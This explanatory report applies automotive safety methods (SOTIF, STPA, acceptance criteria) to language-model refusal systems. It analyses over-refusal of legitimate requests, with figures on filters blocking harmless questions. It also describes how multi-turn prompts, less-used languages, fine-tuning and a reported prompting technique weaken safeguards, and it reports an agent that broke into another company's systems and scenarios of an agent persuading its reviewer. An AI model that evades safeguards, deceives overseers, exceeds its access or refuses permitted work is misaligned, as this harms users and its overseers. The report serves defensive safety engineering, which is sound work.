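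Controllability is the hardest of the three to carry over. A driver nearly always wants to avoid the crash, so assessors using the standard can count on the driver's effort. How much a chatbot developer can count on the user depends on what the user wants. A careful carer who receives a wrong dose may catch the error by checking the package leaflet. A person in crisis may be ambivalent, and a delay or a kind reply could matter. Someone who wants to poison a colleague will use the answer and correct its mistakes, so that user adds no control or reduces it. Control then depends on other people, such as a supplier who questions an order or a reviewer who closes the account, and on the practical difficulty of the act.

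In the BMW method, Werling and colleagues exclude from the evaluation any collision that another road user's misconduct causes and that the automated car cannot prevent. If a chatbot developer excluded all harm caused by users' misconduct, most of the reason for refusals would disappear. A better rule, based on the condition about prevention, is to count the harm whenever a refusal would have made a difference. To apply this rule, the developer has to know what the user could have done without the model.

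Severity also needs more than one scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The carer's case falls far below those thresholds. A safety case for refusals would need a separate criterion for harms to one person at a time, which are less severe but probably much more frequent.

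### The criterion and the test

An acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that is acceptable in actual use. In the carer's example, it might be at most one serious injury a year. With the other invented figures unchanged, the chatbot could then give a dangerous answer to no more than about 0.42% of the people at risk who ask. A validation target is a test result that would support this figure, such as a maximum number of failures in a set number of realistic test conversations. The arithmetic is part of estimating residual risk. Werling and colleagues give a simple automotive example, in which a lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours and field tests can demonstrate that rate.

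A 99% refusal rate on harmful test prompts is at most a validation target. Whether 99% is enough depends on how often people make such requests and what happens when the model fails to refuse, so two products with the same score could differ a thousandfold in the injuries they contribute to.

Developers' capability thresholds serve a different purpose. OpenAI tests models before deployment and sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a new tier of dangerous ability. These scores help OpenAI decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, but they do not establish that the safeguards work well enough.

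### Trying the usual criteria on a chatbot

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) briefly defines the main standard ways that safety engineers set an acceptance criterion. GAMAB, a French railway principle, requires a new system to be at least as good as an existing one. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires engineers to reduce each identified risk unless the cost is extreme. Minimum endogenous mortality requires the system to have a minimal effect on people's overall risk of death. A positive risk balance, which Koopman presents as a utilitarian form of GAMAB, requires the system to cause fewer injuries on average than human drivers do.

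GAMAB is attractive for a chatbot because it needs no absolute figure for acceptable risk. A developer could show that a new model gives harmful help no more often than the model it replaces. But if the older model was never acceptable, passing this comparison does not make the new one acceptable. Rates per conversation can also mislead when use is growing, since a model with the same failure rate and ten times the traffic will produce ten times as many failures.

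ALARP fits well with the many small decisions behind a refusal system, where each extra classifier adds expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing, OpenAI began requiring monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs for its most capable training runs. This monitoring looks for dangerous conduct by the model rather than testing refusals, but the new requirement shows that a developer's view of what is practicable can change after an incident. A more basic weakness of ALARP is that it applies to identified risks, so it offers little help with unknown unsafe scenarios. An ALARP assessment also needs to weigh refusals of legitimate requests against the reduction in risk. Otherwise, refusing nearly everything would be the least expensive way to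 reduce risk.

Minimum endogenous mortality fits language models worst. It limits the risk to each individual, so it can accept a large total number of deaths. If a chatbot added a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for each user, most people would consider that negligible next to their other risks, but with a billion users it would mean 1,000 deaths a year. The criterion also barely addresses a rare catastrophe whose victims never used the product.

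A positive risk balance takes the most work but is the most useful criterion, because it compares the harm a chatbot does with the harm it prevents, for example by directing people to a doctor. Werling and colleagues require the balance to hold separately for light, severe and fatal injuries, with an added safety factor. The same separation would be important for a chatbot, since otherwise thousands of slightly better answers about headaches could offset helping to cause a poisoning.

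### Better than what?

Each comparative criterion needs a baseline, and even for cars the choice is contentious. Koopman cites a US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019, a figure that includes drunk drivers and speeders. The rate was 0.86 on urban roads and 1.65 on rural ones, so a robotic taxi that only matched the national average would be more dangerous in cities than human drivers are. Werling and colleagues note that narrowing the domain reduces risk but can also make the criterion stricter, if human drivers have fewer accidents there. A dosing assistant for pharmacists should similarly be at least as safe as their reference books, which is a much higher standard than matching a web search.

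For dangerous information, whether the added risk is acceptable can depend on the baseline. Suppose that 1% of untrained people who attempted some harmful project would succeed with printed books alone, 4% with a web search, 6% with last year's chatbot and 7% with the new one. The new model adds six percentage points compared with books, three compared with a web search and one compared with last year's chatbot. If evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, ten generations that each add one point can all pass, even though the success rate rises by ten points in total.

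A fixed baseline prevents this drift. In OpenAI's framework, the second tier for biological and chemical weapons measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while the first refers to public information and search engines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. Both companies use these dates to define dangerous capability rather than acceptable risk, but an acceptance criterion could also use a fixed baseline.

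Competition pushes developers to accept more risk. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one determines how much risk the others accept.

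### Refusing too much is also a hazard

Werling and colleagues write safety requirements against needless braking as well as against failing to stop. Safety requirements for language models should likewise cover over-refusal when withholding help can injure someone. A nurse who cannot get an overdose threshold during an emergency is more likely to cause harm than a student who cannot get help with a crime novel, so severity and exposure apply to over-refusal too.

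The way a developer combines safeguards affects both how often a system misses a hazard and how often it reacts to one that isn't there. Werling and colleagues describe three sensors that trigger the brake only if at least two detect a pedestrian, so no single sensor can cause either error. But in many refusal systems, any layer can block the answer. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, such a system will miss 0.1% of harmful requests and block about 3% of harmless ones.

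| Rule for refusing | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer flags the request | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two layers flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The system refuses about 30,000 of every million harmless requests under the first rule and about 300 under the second, but the second lets through 28 times as many harmful requests. Which rule is better depends on how severe each error is and how common each kind of request is, so the acceptance criterion has to cover both.

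Measured rates of over-refusal also depend on the sample. Suppose that 1% of ordinary harmless requests sound dangerous, and that a model refuses 20% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The measured rate would be 20% on a test made up entirely of dangerous-sounding requests, but about 0.25% on a sample of ordinary traffic. The first figure helps developers find weaknesses, but only the second estimates exposure, because its mix of requests comes from the operating domain.

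The 2026 driving study by Feakins and colleagues had neither kind of sample. It found one refused stop command in 120 trials. Even if the commands had been a random sample of what drivers say, that result would be compatible with a true refusal rate from about 0.02% to 4.6%. For a command to stop a car, the lowest rate in that range would be a rare nuisance and the highest would be a serious defect.

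### Do developers say how much risk they accept?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but wrote in a personal capacity. They concluded that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan for quantifying it. They argued that a framework need only point to a process for producing the numbers, and that even a guess is better than leaving the uncertainty unstated. They recognised OpenAI's willingness to keep developing models it rated "high" risk as a qualitative statement of what it would accept, but thought that level far too high.

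The charge was largely fair to the texts they reviewed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but that wording gives no criterion for what is acceptable. For OpenAI, they reviewed the December 2023 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 revision requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a highly capable model, which also leaves the acceptable level undefined.

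Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to the July version, the company no longer promises to bring risk to acceptable absolute levels regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports instead. These must assess the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

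This answers part of the MIRI criticism, since there is now a process for assessing residual risk, and Anthropic's policy page says the reports quantify it. But a company that weighs risks against benefits case by case has not said in advance what result would make it stop. For weapons that an undergraduate-level user could build, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no number for "significantly". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on.

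OpenAI's governance framework goes further than its older document in one respect. The company commits to recording why it considers a model's residual risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. It also commits not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion only defines how severe a harm must be to count, and the passage on accepting risk gives no probability for such an event. A car maker would leave the same gap if it promised to prevent "serious accidents" without specifying how many per million kilometres. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so that wording may change.

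Developers have a reasonable case for caution about putting numbers on acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a long-term aim and attributes the difficulty of matching aviation or nuclear power to the complexity that emerges with each new level of capability. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. Khlaaf, who does not defend the industry's methods, agrees that tolerable risk is hard to determine for these systems because engineers cannot quantify their failures as they do for conventional control equipment. Car makers can start from accident statistics covering billions of hours of driving, but no comparable record exists for AI-assisted catastrophes.

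That defence is much weaker for common harms in a narrow domain. A developer that runs a medicines assistant can count conversations, follow up on incidents and compare the results with those of existing advice services. It could publish provisional limits on dangerous answers and on refusals of legitimate questions, and revise both as evidence comes in.

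## Finding unsafe scenarios nobody has listed

A stated operating domain narrows the search for unsafe behaviour, but engineers still have to find the scenarios that nobody has thought of. For the US government study *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) asked specialists how their organisations do this. The specialists named structured analysis, driving on roads and test tracks, and simulation, usually in combination. For example, a road test may reveal a new kind of failure by luck, and engineers can then simulate many variations of it. The specialists doubted that anyone would ever find all the unknown unsafe scenarios.

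Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers on generating driving scenarios. Most techniques start from recorded traffic, while others search for dangerous settings, combine small building blocks, rely on experts or sample at random. The review concluded that none of them yet produces scenarios that meet the requirements of ISO 21448. One difficulty is that the standard has no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the operating domain. A developer who applies these methods to refusals should therefore use several that miss different scenarios.

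### Going through the system part by part

The ISO standard divides a driving system into sensing, planning and acting, with separate subclauses for planning algorithms and for sensors and actuators. For each part, engineers ask what it cannot do, then what in the operating domain would expose that limit.

Becker and colleagues did this for a generic system that drives on highways while the driver stands by to take over. They identified 59 potential triggering events from the limits of the sensors, algorithms and overall system, and 22 from foreseeable misuse. One example is a crosswind or black ice, which the camera cannot detect. Another is a swerve by the vehicle ahead, which the system may follow when lane markings are missing. The study included no simulation or testing, so all 81 entries are hypotheses. ISO also calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone establishes that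 it can cause the reaction.

For a language model that refuses requests, sensing roughly corresponds to the input filter, planning to the model, and acting to the output filter and any tools the model can use. The entries below are invented examples.

| Part | Possible insufficiency | Condition to test |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | It reads each message separately | A request that the user spreads over several messages |
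| Model | It recognises distress poorly in some languages | Faint signs of distress in one of those languages |
| Output filter | It cannot interpret formulas | A dangerous quantity inside a spreadsheet formula |
| Tools | Nothing checks the text that a search returns | A web page with a dose that the model would not give unprompted |

This analysis needs little equipment and shows which team should fix a problem. It reveals less about the model itself, which engineers can't easily divide further, and it can miss failures that arise between parts. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing safeguards both separately and in realistic conditions, because one strong layer can hide a weak one. It also cites a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most examine the model but not its deployment.

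Testing both ways can reveal a triggering condition. Suppose the model and the output filter each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. If their errors were unrelated, about 10 requests would get past both. If 60 get past both, the layers share a weakness, and those 60 requests are the best place to look for its cause.

Some developers sell a model without knowing which filters or tools their customers will add. Conrad and Schildbach similarly analysed their motorway planner "out of context", without a particular vehicle in mind. A model supplier can analyse its model this way by writing down what it assumes about the rest of the product. The company that builds the product then has to check those assumptions.

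### Asking how each action could go wrong

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the interactions between parts. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. They use guide words to ask whether each control action could be dangerous if missing, wrong, too early or late, or too short or long. Finally, they work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could arise.

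Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a single hazard of a driverless car, coming too close to a pedestrian. The car could do this by failing to stop for a person in its lane or by leaving its lane towards a person nearby. The team found 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved a remote human operator. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. The team then removed scenarios that only a fault, such as a broken control unit, could cause, because these belong to functional safety. That left 55, which they linked to 18 triggering conditions. For instance, low sun can blind a sensor, so the car reacts too late to someone in its path.

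STPA does not supply the hazards, and the Braunschweig team warns that forgetting one kind of hazardous behaviour means missing every scenario that follows from it. They found the method more systematic than expert brainstorming, but left open how to check that an analysis is thorough and whether the method would scale to a complete vehicle.

The guide words work well for refusals. The table applies them to an output filter that can stop an answer and close the session, again with invented examples.

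| Guide word | Unsafe action | Condition that might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The filter lets a dangerous dose through | The answer gives the dose in tablets rather than milligrams |
| Wrong | The filter blocks an overdose threshold that a nurse needs | The nurse's urgent wording resembles a crisis |
| Too late | The filter stops the answer after the dose has appeared on the screen | The dose comes in the first sentence |
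| Too long | The session stays closed when the user asks for a helpline | The user writes again just after a block |

The late block is easy to overlook. A test that records only whether the filter stopped the answer would count it as a success, even though the user has already read the dose.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Several of the causes lay outside the model. Staff might delay a shutdown to finish urgent work, or the agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. Another scenario involved a bug in the function that resets the agent's memory. Graubohm and colleagues would have removed that scenario as a fault, and an analysis of refusals should also pass such cases to the people who handle software defects.

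Mylius compared the results with an earlier sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive. The comparison shows that STPA can add causes to an existing list. As Mylius acknowledges, it does not show that STPA finds more than another systematic method would. To indicate the effort required, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

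The choice of method also affects what analysts find. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to an AI coding agent inside a generic developer. STPA drew attention to delays that make a correct intervention useless. A method that follows ordinary variation in people's work showed how safeguards could weaken gradually, or suddenly if the company replaced the model but left the monitors tuned to the old one. A refusal classifier could become mismatched with its model in the same way. A review of published safety frameworks found control actions with no named person or team responsible for them.

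Carlucci and colleagues think other analysts would plausibly produce different sets of hazards from the same sources. A developer could measure this by having two teams analyse the same product independently. If their lists barely overlap, neither list is close to complete.

### Combining factors from a table

Engineers can also list the features of a situation and combine them. Becker and colleagues collected 210 variables in 41 subcategories, partly from the codes that US officials use to record fatal crashes. These codes were especially useful for identifying odd behaviour by other road users, such as swaying trailers or pedestrians without lights. Becker and colleagues meant the list to prompt ideas rather than serve as a checklist.

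For a chatbot, a small table might have ten languages, six formats (such as plain text, a table or computer code), five kinds of user or persona, four conversation lengths and three levels of tool use. The number of full combinations is

10 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 3,600.

Testers can instead use combinatorial testing, choosing combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. There are 299 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. Each test uses one of the ten languages and one of the six formats, so covering those 60 pairs takes at least 60 tests. For this table, 60 tests are enough to cover all 299 pairs. ISO lists a report on this technique in the standard's bibliography.

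The smaller set of 60 tests will find a failure that depends on at most two factors and happens every time. The model's failure with the carer who asks about her mother's medicines is harder to find because it depends on her language, the length of the conversation and what she reveals about herself. Ten languages, four conversation lengths and five kinds of user make 200 combinations, and 60 tests can cover at most 60 of them. Covering every three-factor combination in the whole table would take at least 300 tests.

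Language models' responses also vary from one run to the next. If a certain language and format together cause a failure 5% of the time, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Repeating each of the 60 tests 59 times would take 3,540 conversations, almost as many as the 3,600 needed to run every combination once. Running the full set is then better, because it includes each pair of language and format 60 times while varying everything else.

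A more basic limit is that the table contains only factors somebody thought to include. If nobody lists "the user pasted text from a scanned leaflet", testers will test that condition only by accident, however many combinations they run.

### Letting recorded data suggest a condition

Recorded data can point to a factor that is missing from the table. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) investigates why a detector missed objects when using lidar, a laser distance sensor. Experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of how factors change one another's probabilities. The factors included weather, reflections and occlusion (a blocked view of an object). The team estimated the probabilities from 80% of the recordings and used the other 20% for testing.

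The test looked for outcomes to which the network assigned a low probability. An outcome counted as rare if it was as unlikely as the least likely 5% of outcomes in the training data, and the program flagged a scene when more than 5% of its outcomes were rare. On average, it flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to study individually.

When the experts examined the scenes flagged for missed objects, they suggested a new triggering condition in 33 and found none in 29. They mentioned traffic density in 20 scenes. After the team added it to the network, the number of flagged scenes fell by about 25% for missed objects and about 50% for occlusion. The experts therefore accepted it as a condition that affects both. They rejected another candidate, whether a vehicle was parked or moving, because adding it made the results worse. They couldn't decide whether city driving mattered,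 because the data had only 863 points from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from highways.

Developers could do something similar with chatbot conversations. Suppose a model of past failures predicts that 4 of the 200 medical conversations in a group will contain unsafe answers, but reviewers find 14. If the predicted rate were correct, fewer than 1 in 10,000 such groups would have that many. The reviewers might then notice that most of the 14 users had pasted text from scanned leaflets, and add that factor to the table.

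The method depends on someone recognising the failures in the records. If a developer keeps only conversations that its safety classifier flagged, the data will lack the failures the classifier misses. A random sample of all conversations avoids this problem, but people have to read many harmless ones. Labels can also be wrong, and Adee and colleagues' experts attributed eight of the flagged scenes to labelling errors. Even an accepted condition may only be correlated with the real cause. For example, an unidentified third factor could explain the apparent effect of traffic density.

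### Searching automatically

Automated search can look for failures before they occur in use. The framework in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model proposed a layout, another criticised it, and the simulator ran the revised version. Depending on the result, the program either varied a layout that had caused problems or tried a new one.

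The experiment compared this search with two ways of placing objects at random. Each method produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted each layout 50 times. It succeeded in 82.0% of attempts when the random layouts had 1 to 10 obstacles and in 79.6% when they had 5 to 10. The language model's layouts led to fewer successes and more collisions. However, they usually had the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, so crowding alone may explain some of the difference. Random layouts with as many objects would have made a fairer comparison.

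The search also covered the space of possible layouts less evenly than random placement, which found one very difficult layout by chance. Some of the language model's layouts had more than the permitted ten obstacles, so a failure in one of those lies outside the operating domain and provides little evidence about safety within it. The paper sensibly recommends using random generation for breadth and the language model for difficult cases.

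Automated red teaming, in which a program looks for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, often works in a similar loop. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker revises the prompt. The main difference is that a simulator can count collisions, while the judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

Small errors by the judge matter a lot when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the judge catches all of them, but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers then receive about 110 flagged answers, of which about 100 are harmless. A search makes this worse because it returns to prompts that scored well, so it may end up selecting for the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. Wang and colleagues ask testers to define a breach by the product's own safety rules, and note that researchers have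 moved from matching keywords to scoring harm with detailed rubrics.

Red teaming also tends to find adversarial conditions, since the program keeps whatever wording works, however strange. To find natural conditions, a developer can start the search from real conversations and allow only changes that an ordinary user might make. Wang and colleagues also suggest that some human testers of a workplace assistant should act as ordinary office workers and others as intruders.

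### Natural conditions that weaken refusals

Long conversations are the natural triggering condition with the clearest support, because OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards became less reliable as exchanges grew longer. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report that models trained to resist a single hostile message remained highly vulnerable when the attacker spread the attempt over several turns. A good score on single questions is therefore poor evidence about conversations, although the attack result does not show how often ordinary users run into the weakness.

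Unusual formats can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues argue that tone, accent or sarcasm in speech may get past safety filters, and that real speech includes background noise, interruptions and switching between languages. Tests that use a computer-generated voice miss much of this. The driving assistant that changed lanes after an empty transcription shows that a speech system can also fail when it receives no usable speech.

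Less-used languages are a likely triggering condition, since developers usually have fewer safety examples in them. To test one, a developer could have careful translators translate 500 English requests that the policy forbids. Suppose the model gives harmful help in both languages for 4 requests, only in English for 6, and only in the other language for 24. The failure rate is then 2% in English and 5.6% in the other language. If the language made no difference, the 30 requests with different results should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 700 experiments.

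A result like this would show that the model refuses the translated requests less reliably, but not why. The translators may have softened the wording, or a technical term may have no common equivalent. The harm may also be smaller than the failure rate suggests if the model writes so poorly in the language that its instructions are useless. Testers should therefore check the quality of the answers as well as whether the model refused.

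Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, is a root cause rather than a triggering condition, because it happens before any conversation begins. According to Wang and colleagues, someone with access to a model's weights can generally break its safeguards with a few rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals, because it changes the same weights. A company that teaches a model its house style might weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Because fine-tuning can create new insufficiencies or enlarge old ones, the results of earlier refusal tests may no longer hold. The company should repeat those tests on the fine-tuned model, even if none of its training examples had anything to do with safety.

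### One scenario or a whole class

The number of failures a discovery method finds can overstate the number of distinct weaknesses. In the robot experiment, two of the three worst layouts were an original and its refined version. Both had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, so they probably exposed the same weakness. A search that varies scenarios already known to cause failures will produce many related cases like these, so 300 failed prompts might reflect 300 separate problems or only three.

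Graubohm and colleagues' results show why sorting failures is difficult. Some triggering conditions were linked to more than 40 of the 55 loss scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions. The number of conditions also depended on how finely the team divided them. ISO suggests distinguishing rain, sleet, falling snow, settled snow, hail and fog, among others, but the team used only rain, wet roads, dirty roads and a dirty vehicle. These were enough to try out the method, but an engineer choosing a sensor would need the finer list because fog and hail may affect the sensor differently.

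Developers can group failures by their descriptions, as the robot framework does, or ask a language model to sort them. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to group their loss scenarios but warn that such help can skew which scenarios analysts consider. Failures with similar descriptions may not share a cause. Two conversations about medicines may fail for unrelated reasons, while a question about medicine and one about explosives may both fail because the dangerous part is in a table.

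A proposed class is more credible if it predicts new failures. Suppose a developer suspects that the model misses dangerous doses when the user asks for a table late in a long conversation. Testers write 50 new long conversations with a late request for a table, 50 long ones without a table, and 50 short ones with a table. If the model fails in 18 conversations in the first group and 1 in each of the others, the class is probably real and requires both the length and the table. If it fails in none of the new conversations, the original failure was narrower than the developer thought, or happened by chance.

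The boundary of the class then determines what the developer tries to fix. If the class is too narrow, the model may learn to refuse one wording of a request but still comply with another. If it is too broad, the model may start refusing every request for a medication table, including those from nurses and carers who need one.

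## Reducing the unsafe scenarios step by step

Once developers find a class of failures, they try to move it from known unsafe (Area 2) to known safe (Area 1) by improving the system or restricting its use. They then test again and resume searching for other failures.

ISO's 2019 specification illustrates this loop with an emergency brake. The brake's radar picks up echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans, which the software can misclassify as obstacles. Needless braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the engineers limit how hard or how long the brake can act. When they test the known scenarios again, the only remaining problem is that the brake still reacts to a moving beverage can. They accept this because they assume that a can very seldom moves in front of a car.

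A known unsafe scenario can therefore stay in Area 2, but ISO sets two conditions. The probability of a hazardous event must be below the validation target, and no scenario may be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle, such as a structure that always makes it brake too hard. The second condition matters for refusals. Suppose a model fails in every risky conversation in a language that accounts for 0.1% of risky conversations. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but people who write in that language have no protection.

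### The types of modification

ISO sorts the possible measures into four groups. The last column gives a counterpart for each in a system that refuses requests.

| Measure | Example for a car | Counterpart for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the system | A more accurate sensor or a better recognition algorithm | Further refusal training, or a new classifier |
| Restrict the function | Lane keeping steers less when it cannot see the lane clearly | Blocking a topic, removing a tool, or limiting access to vetted users |
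| Hand over to a person | A clearer warning that the driver must take control | Passing the conversation to a trained reviewer or a crisis line |
| Reduce foreseeable misuse | A warning when the driver lets go of the wheel | A question about the user's situation before the model gives a dose |

For the carer who asks about her mother's medicines, retraining might teach the model to recognise faint signs of distress in her language, but it would also change the weights the model uses in every other conversation. A new classifier is easier to add and remove because it doesn't change the model. Blocking all questions about dangerous doses in her language would be quicker than either, and would work even if nobody understood why the model failed, but other carers would lose answers they need.

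A restriction can also be partial. In one of ISO's examples, the afternoon sun blinds a car's camera, and the car continues with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. The user still gets some help, but the fallback model receives the flagged requests, so its refusals need testing too.

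Handover is harder for a chatbot than for a car with a driver in the seat. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes the requirements for a robotaxi to get help from a remote assistant. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the situation, have the time and the controls to resolve it, and not make a mistake that the car cannot correct. The assistant may also need to review what happened before the call. Similarly, a reviewer who joined the carer's conversation at the fortieth message and read only the last question would miss the signs that the model missed.

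The misuse measures mostly try to correct users' false beliefs about the system. Drivers let go of the wheel because they trust lane keeping too much, and chatbot users can likewise put too much trust in an answer about a dose. Users can also be wrong about which safeguards are active. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users who know that a safeguard has changed an answer have a reason to check that answer.

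### One model in two forms

In November 2026, Anthropic used restriction on a large scale. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

This arrangement changes who can use the model's dangerous knowledge, but it does not repair any insufficiency in the model, because both versions have the same knowledge. Fable's safety depends on classifiers that recognise forbidden requests, while the safety of Mythos depends more on the vetting and on whether approved organisations keep control of their accounts. The two versions also need separate operating domains, because writing code to exploit a software flaw may be unsafe behaviour in one and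 the intended use of the other.

Because the versions share a model, comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the previous pair, reports that Mythos scored 60.9% on a coding benchmark and Fable scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. Weaker models completed the tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted. The loss for ordinary users may be larger or smaller, depending on how often their work looks like hacking.

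### Whether a fix covers the class

The loop reduces risk only if a fix works on conversations the developers have not seen. For machine learning in general, ISO recommends testing a trained system on separately collected data, because it may have learned coincidental features of the training examples.

The hypothetical class from the previous section illustrates what to check. In that class, a model gives dangerous doses when the user asks for a table late in a long conversation. Suppose the model failed in 18 of 50 such conversations, and the developer trains it on those 18. The table below compares invented results for three possible patches.

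| Test | Before the patch | Narrow patch | Overly broad patch | Good patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 conversations that failed | 18 fail | 0 fail | 0 fail | 0 fail |
| 50 new conversations of the same class | 18 fail | 16 fail | 1 fails | 2 fail |
| 200 harmless requests for a medication table | 4 refused | 4 refused | 70 refused | 6 refused |

Retesting the original failures cannot distinguish between the three patches. Finding the one that is too narrow requires testing on new conversations, and harmless requests reveal the one that is too broad.

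Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained against single hostile messages were still weak to the same kind of attempt spread over several turns, which suggests that patches may be narrow. Cars can have a similar problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that when one network learns the whole driving task, it is hard to tell which training data would correct an unwanted behavior.

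The best-documented repair of 2026 followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the response. The company trained a new classifier, which blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. A US government testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The 99% figure shows that the repair worked on the reported technique, and corresponds to the first row of the table. The announcement has no figure for the second row, which would show how the classifier handles related techniques that nobody had reported. (An attacker would also go looking for those, a separate difficulty.)

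A scenario can also leave the unsafe set because the developer changes the policy. Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them, so much of what the Amazon technique had obtained was no longer forbidden. The new policy may well be right, since Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. But such a change reduces the number of known failures without improving recognition, so developers should report it separately from repairs.

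### What fixes do to harmless requests

ISO requires engineers to estimate how each measure affects the intended function. For refusals, the main effect to estimate is over-refusal. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported Anthropic's admission that the classifier it added after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

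Some of this over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a margin of probably harmless requests, so that a dangerous request is still blocked if a classifier slightly misjudges it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That average included many sessions unrelated to the restricted subjects. In biology, the company blocked almost all queries, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

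Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block about two months later. Staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system switched to the weaker model about 85% less often for biology questions. Developers who do not yet understand a risk can likewise restrict a whole subject first, then allow the harmless parts as their systems get better at recognizing them. In the meantime, the restriction also affects users with legitimate questions.

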